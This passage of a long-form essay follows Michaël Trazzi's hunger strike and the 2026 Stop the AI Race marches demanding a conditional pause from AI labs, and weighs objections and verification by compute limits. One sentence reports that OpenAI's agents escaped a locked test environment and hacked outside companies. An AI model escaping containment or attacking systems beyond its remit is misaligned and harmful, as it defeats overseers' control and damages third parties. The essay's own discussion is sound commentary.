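On Lemmy, a discussion site similar to Reddit, commenters were mostly scornful of the statements by Sheremet and colleagues. In the most popular comment, a reader called the strike a misguided waste of time and told the strikers to protest about the climate instead. Another found it telling that they would starve themselves over a hypothetical danger and not over the harm AI was already doing. A blogger and a comment thread are a tiny sample, and people who are quietly persuaded seldom post about it. But this is the kind of reaction Samin had predicted, from people who heard about the fast and came away no more worried about extinction.

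Neither company gave the strikers what they wanted. Neither immediately replied to Business Insider's request for comment, and Morgan wrote the following February that the companies had not responded. According to the invitation to the premiere of Trazzi's film about the strike, at the San Francisco venue Mox, however, the protest "even forced a public response from Google DeepMind". Both accounts could be true if DeepMind gave a journalist a general statement about safety, but this is a guess. The invitation does not quote the response or claim that Hassabis made the promise.

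Trazzi also said during the strike that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had encouraged him in the street. According to a commenter who had read his posts, he had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, a DeepMind researcher who was vaguely sympathetic. All of these accounts rely on Trazzi's word. They are plausible because many people in AI laboratories worry about extinction, but for the same reason the support may not mean much. Samin asked whether any of these employees had changed their minds or would now do anything differently, and there is no public evidence that they did.

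### The film

Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument with Samin at the end of the year. On 8 January 2026, he released a 22-minute documentary that he and a small team had spent about three months making. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), the post announcing it, he called the film the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had fasted and what the main effects had been. He added that much more had happened that the film didn't include.

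It was a much quicker production than the SB 1047 documentary, but as a reply to Samin it has an obvious weakness, because Trazzi was both the director and one of the three subjects. The standard he chose, "net positive", is also very hard to fail. Posting predictions in advance, as Samin had suggested, would have been a better test. If Trazzi had written in September that he expected, say, a statement from Hassabis by Christmas, anybody could have checked.

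### Hassabis at Davos

On 20 January 2026, twelve days after the film came out, Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi had asked for. Emily Chang of Bloomberg was interviewing him during the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause.

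Hassabis replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. He said he had always dreamed that the best minds in the world would work together on the final steps towards AGI. He compared this to CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, and wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to take part as well as engineers.

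He qualified this by saying that a pause by one company, one country, or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". According to Stellar Moments, he turned instead to cooperation between the heads of the laboratories, and said he was on good terms with nearly all of them.

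AI safety advocates applauded the answer online. Wright was less impressed because it was easy to say, since nobody expects all of DeepMind's competitors to agree to a pause anytime soon. He was right, and the same was true of the statement Trazzi had sought with his hunger strike, because Trazzi had deliberately made his request easy to grant.

Hassabis still did not quite grant Trazzi's request. Trazzi had asked for a commitment from DeepMind, but Hassabis only said, in reply to a hypothetical question, what he would personally advocate. His condition was also harder to meet, because it required the whole world to agree, not just the other major AI companies.

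There is very little evidence linking Hassabis's answer to the strike. Chang's question resembles Trazzi's request, and it came soon after a protest outside Hassabis's office and a film about it. But neither Chang nor Hassabis mentions the strike in the exchange that Wright quotes, and a pause that depends on everyone else pausing is an obvious idea that many other people had proposed. Hassabis also said he was already on record about what he wanted, and presented the CERN idea as an old one. The strike may have made an interviewer a little more likely to ask. A stronger claim would need a statement from Chang, Hassabis or a colleague, and none of them seems to have made one.

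Hassabis went further in July 2026. Semafor reports that he called for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and said the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. That slowdown would depend on the discovery of a danger, whereas Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop as soon as its rivals would, whether or not a danger had been found. Semafor connects the proposal to "Plan A", in which AI researchers propose international collaboration and a coordinated delay, and does not mention the hunger strike.

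## The Stop the AI Race marches of 2026

Trazzi used Hassabis's answer at Davos to press the other companies. He founded a protest group, Stop the AI Race, which began inviting people in early 2026 to march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote in the invitation that Hassabis had "taken the first step" and that it was now the turn of Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The group added that "public pressure works", although little besides timing connects Hassabis's answer to the hunger strike.

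They wanted each of the three men to publicly promise the same conditional pause that Trazzi had asked of Hassabis. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous models. Trazzi (2026) brought this up in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* two days before the march.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

On Saturday 21 March the protesters gathered outside Anthropic, then went to OpenAI in Mission Bay and xAI in the Mission District. Trazzi's coalition included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley professor Will Fithian, and people from the campaign groups PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First. Another ally was David Krueger, who had helped set up a British government institute on AI risk. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger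 came to think many of the field's methods were "silly", and he now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter, the Anthropic hunger striker, also came.

Trazzi had expected about 140 people. Futurism put the crowd outside Anthropic at nearly 200, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a report for the television station ABC7, put it at "dozens". Neither explained how the crowd was counted. Trazzi called the protest the biggest on AI safety in US history. He may well be right, but the record was low, and a London march three weeks earlier had been larger. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people there, who also asked chief executives to support a pause.

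### How the promise would work

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and A promises first. B keeps training new models, so A may too. If B then makes the same promise, each has agreed to stop as long as the other does.

| | B has not promised | B has promised |
|---|---|---|
| **A has not promised** | Both may carry on | Both may carry on |
| **A has promised** | Both may carry on | Both stop, once each can check the other |

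The promise binds neither company until both have made it, so a company risks little by going first. AI companies often say that they race only because their rivals do. A company that means this should be willing to make the promise, and one that refuses should give another reason for continuing to race.

During the hunger strike, Trazzi asked Hassabis to stop if the other companies *agreed* to stop, so promises from all of them would have met the condition. In 2026 he asked for a pause if every other major lab "credibly does the same". If that means actually stopping, each lab can wait for the others to stop first and keep training without breaking its word, so they would still need to agree on a date.

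Trazzi seems to have thought this could come later. He told ABC7 in March that he thought the conditional pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it. Krueger had a similar order in mind. He wanted company leaders to agree to one first, then the United States and China, and then everybody else.

### Expecting and committing

Anthropic came closer to the demand in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without much human oversight. Trazzi had given this danger as his reason for fasting.

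The company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that it would help to build systems for verifying a slowdown. It said that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Trazzi objected to the word "expect", arguing that a chief executive who expects to pause has not committed to pausing. The difference matters because a company that only expected to pause could carry on without breaking its word. Anthropic's sentence also allowed the company to slow down instead of stopping, and applied only after somebody had built the verification systems.

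Anthropic could have made the promise before that last condition was met. Trazzi was asking companies to stop only if the others *credibly* stopped, so Anthropic could still have refused to pause until it could check on its rivals.

Trazzi's argument relies too heavily on a commitment. Anthropic had already made one in its scaling policy and then removed it. A public promise would have made a retreat more embarrassing and given protesters something definite to quote, but a company under enough commercial pressure could drop it too.

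A chief executive's informal remarks can be hard to pin down, as the organisers' own accounts show. In the invitation to the March protest, they wrote that Amodei had told an audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In the invitation to the next march, they quoted him much more vaguely, as saying only that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The same invitation cited OpenAI's charter as a promising precedent because it commits the company to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to AGI. That commitment differs from a mutual pause because the leading laboratory could carry on.

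### A wider coalition in July

The second march, first planned for 27 June, took place on Saturday 11 July under the name The AI Protest. The organisers left out xAI and added Google. Protesters met outside OpenAI, crossed the Fourth Street bridge to Anthropic and continued to Google DeepMind's office. Trazzi had predicted about 200 people from 13 groups. In *Photos*, for the local news site Mission Local, Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds", and the novelist Robin Sloan, who marched, put the crowd in the "low hundreds".

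The demand was still addressed to chief executives, but Trazzi was now trying to reach many more people outside AI safety. He recommended an article arguing that the movement "needs normies". He also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected half the marchers to come from "random anti-data-center-type groups" and thought this was "how this basically has to work".

*You should come to the AI protest*, a post that Trazzi recommended, told AI researchers to expect nurses, artists, climate advocates, people worried about data centres' water use, and perhaps chants of "Quit Your Job". It argued that AI company staff could march without opposing their employers, because the companies had "gestured at" a pause without committing to one. For nervous employees, it suggested a small-scale version of the conditional pause, in which each would agree to come only if enough colleagues did.

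The coalition had an obvious drawback. A conditional pause would stop companies from training more powerful models but let them keep running the ones they had, so it might do nothing for somebody who came because of a data centre's water use or because a chatbot had already taken their work. A coalition's bigger crowd makes a demand harder to ignore, but it is weaker evidence that people support that particular demand.

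Sloan joined the march because he supported Trazzi's specific demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that he would not have joined a march about "AI BAD", but admired this one because it had "an actual objective" that somebody "could conceivably" meet. He didn't want to outlaw language models, and he thought businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the existing ones. He thought a pause would give people time to make sense of them, even if the danger was less than existential. He also enjoyed the march and wondered who had paid for its marching band.

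Sloan thought the spirit of the demand "shines clearly through" in the Anthropic Institute's statement. Trazzi objected to the word "expects" in the same sentence, so the two evidently wanted different amounts of proof.

### Stop AI, PauseAI and nonviolence

A huge "PAUSE AI" banner hung outside OpenAI that day, but PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are separate groups. PauseAI campaigns mainly for an international treaty, which China would also have to sign, while Stop the AI Race began by asking companies for promises. Their aims are compatible enough that PauseAI's supporters joined the marches.

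Stop AI, Reichstadter's former group, wants a permanent ban instead of a pause. In 2025, Trazzi noted that its members had chained themselves to OpenAI and got into some trouble for it. His own group's marches were more conventional. The organisers described the first as nonviolent, and they told people to bring their families and dogs to the second, which was to have a police escort throughout.

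### Objections to a conditional pause

People often object that China would race ahead if America paused. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of this objection. A supporter of a pause keeps explaining that both countries would have to stop, and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. Trazzi's demand also addresses the objection by making a pause conditional on others stopping. In the March invitation, the condition covered every other lab in the world, and by July he was naming China in it.

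This protects the companies, but it also makes the condition much harder to meet. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a better criticism of conditional pauses in general, not of Trazzi's group specifically. It accepts that serious proposals involve a coordinated, verified slowdown among the few who can build the most capable systems. But it objects that governments will not hold back, because they increasingly connect AI with survival, influence and military advantage. Armed forces fear being surprised, and states don't want to depend on somebody else's technology.

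If that is right, promises from chief executives would not be enough, because their governments could tell them to continue. Trazzi had no full answer to this in July. Krueger argues that China has shown more interest than America in slowing down. Alexander's supporter adds that the side that is behind would gain more from a pause, and that low-level talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. These are reasons to ask China, though Alexander admits it might still refuse.

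Another worry is that a company could announce a pause and keep training in secret. The March invitation called for independent auditors, and Trazzi has proposed verifying a pause by limiting computing power. Training frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas or code. In Alexander's dialogue, each country monitors the other's data centres, much as countries have monitored nuclear weapons. Krueger has suggested that the most robust method is to stop making advanced AI chips altogether.

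A limit on computing power would make large-scale cheating harder, but inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which can happen in the same buildings. Somebody would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods would let a company build a stronger model with the same number of chips. Trazzi and Yampolskiy had a similar problem in 2018, when they could not say where to cap an AGI's hardware.

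Trazzi does not seem to have settled who counts as a major developer. His wording shifted between "every other lab in the world", "every other major lab" and every other major AI company plus China. If the list is long, one small company could release all the others from their promise by refusing, but a developer left off a shorter list could keep working and catch up.

A week after the March protest, Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) relayed questions from Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Trazzi had interviewed for his film about SB 1047, about a pause deal between America and China. Ball asked what specific test AI would have to pass before development resumed, and who would decide whether it had passed. Alexander's supporter suggests agreeing beforehand on "green lines" for resuming, but someone would still have to set them. The protesters' demand has no end date and no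 test, which helps keep it simple.

### From chief executives to City Hall

In July, Trazzi said that executives were listening. Events over the next two months made his claim seem more plausible. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

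In September, Amodei endorsed slowing the race, Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. Trazzi wrote that both Amodei and Altman had called for the government to intervene in the pace of frontier development. The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster* (2026) summed up AI leaders' answer that weekend to whether the field was moving too fast as an overwhelming yes, and President Trump's as "hell, no".

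Executives had moved a long way towards Trazzi's view of the problem, but Amodei and Altman could call for the government to slow everyone down without making the promise or binding their own companies to anything. They were also probably not responding to the marchers in particular, since two other events would each have given them a more pressing reason to speak than a few hundred people in Mission Bay. Ten days after the July march, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

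On 15 September, Trazzi announced a march for Thursday the 17th and complained that the federal government had not answered the executives' calls. He now wanted the mayor of San Francisco and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. He asked company employees to join. The planned route ran from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall.

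If executives say that only a government can slow the race, it is reasonable to ask a government to slow it. Mikhail Samin had told Trazzi much the same during the hunger strike.

But the new demand dropped the best feature of the old one, which was that a pause would depend on what other developers did. A pause enforced only in San Francisco would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but leave developers in other cities and countries free to continue, which is the one-sided pause that Alexander said almost nobody wanted. The companies could also move the work elsewhere. The demand made more sense as a way to get attention or push Washington to act, but Sloan had marched in July because somebody could actually meet the objective.

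The turnout was also far smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters for the television station KTVU. It was the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. The timing probably explains much of the drop, because Trazzi gave two days' notice for a march that started at nine on a workday morning, while the earlier two were on Saturdays. Still, AI was widely covered in the news that week, and the group could not use that attention to draw a large crowd.

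In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative website, Eastman (2026) mocked the protesters as a "small but vocal contingent" with apocalyptic predictions, and said the march took place on the Friday. It was fair to call the group small, but "manufactured" is harder to defend. T-shirts and robots show only that somebody had organised the protest, and the heads of the companies were voicing some of the same fears.

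### October and November

Other groups led the larger protests that followed. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit founded by climate activists and by civil rights and union leaders, held a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development and action from Congress. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke there, so the group was still active and working with the kind of coalition Trazzi had sought in July.

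About 150 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, according to Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to 'please stop'* (2026). Roughly a third were journalists. Stop AI and a new group, Ban RSI, had each called a protest. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Coxon spoke, and said he was optimistic about humanity's future if the companies agreed to slow down and accept strict regulation.

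Neither KQED nor Gazetteer SF mentions Trazzi, and it is unclear whether he attended either event. His group does not seem to have held another march of its own by early December.
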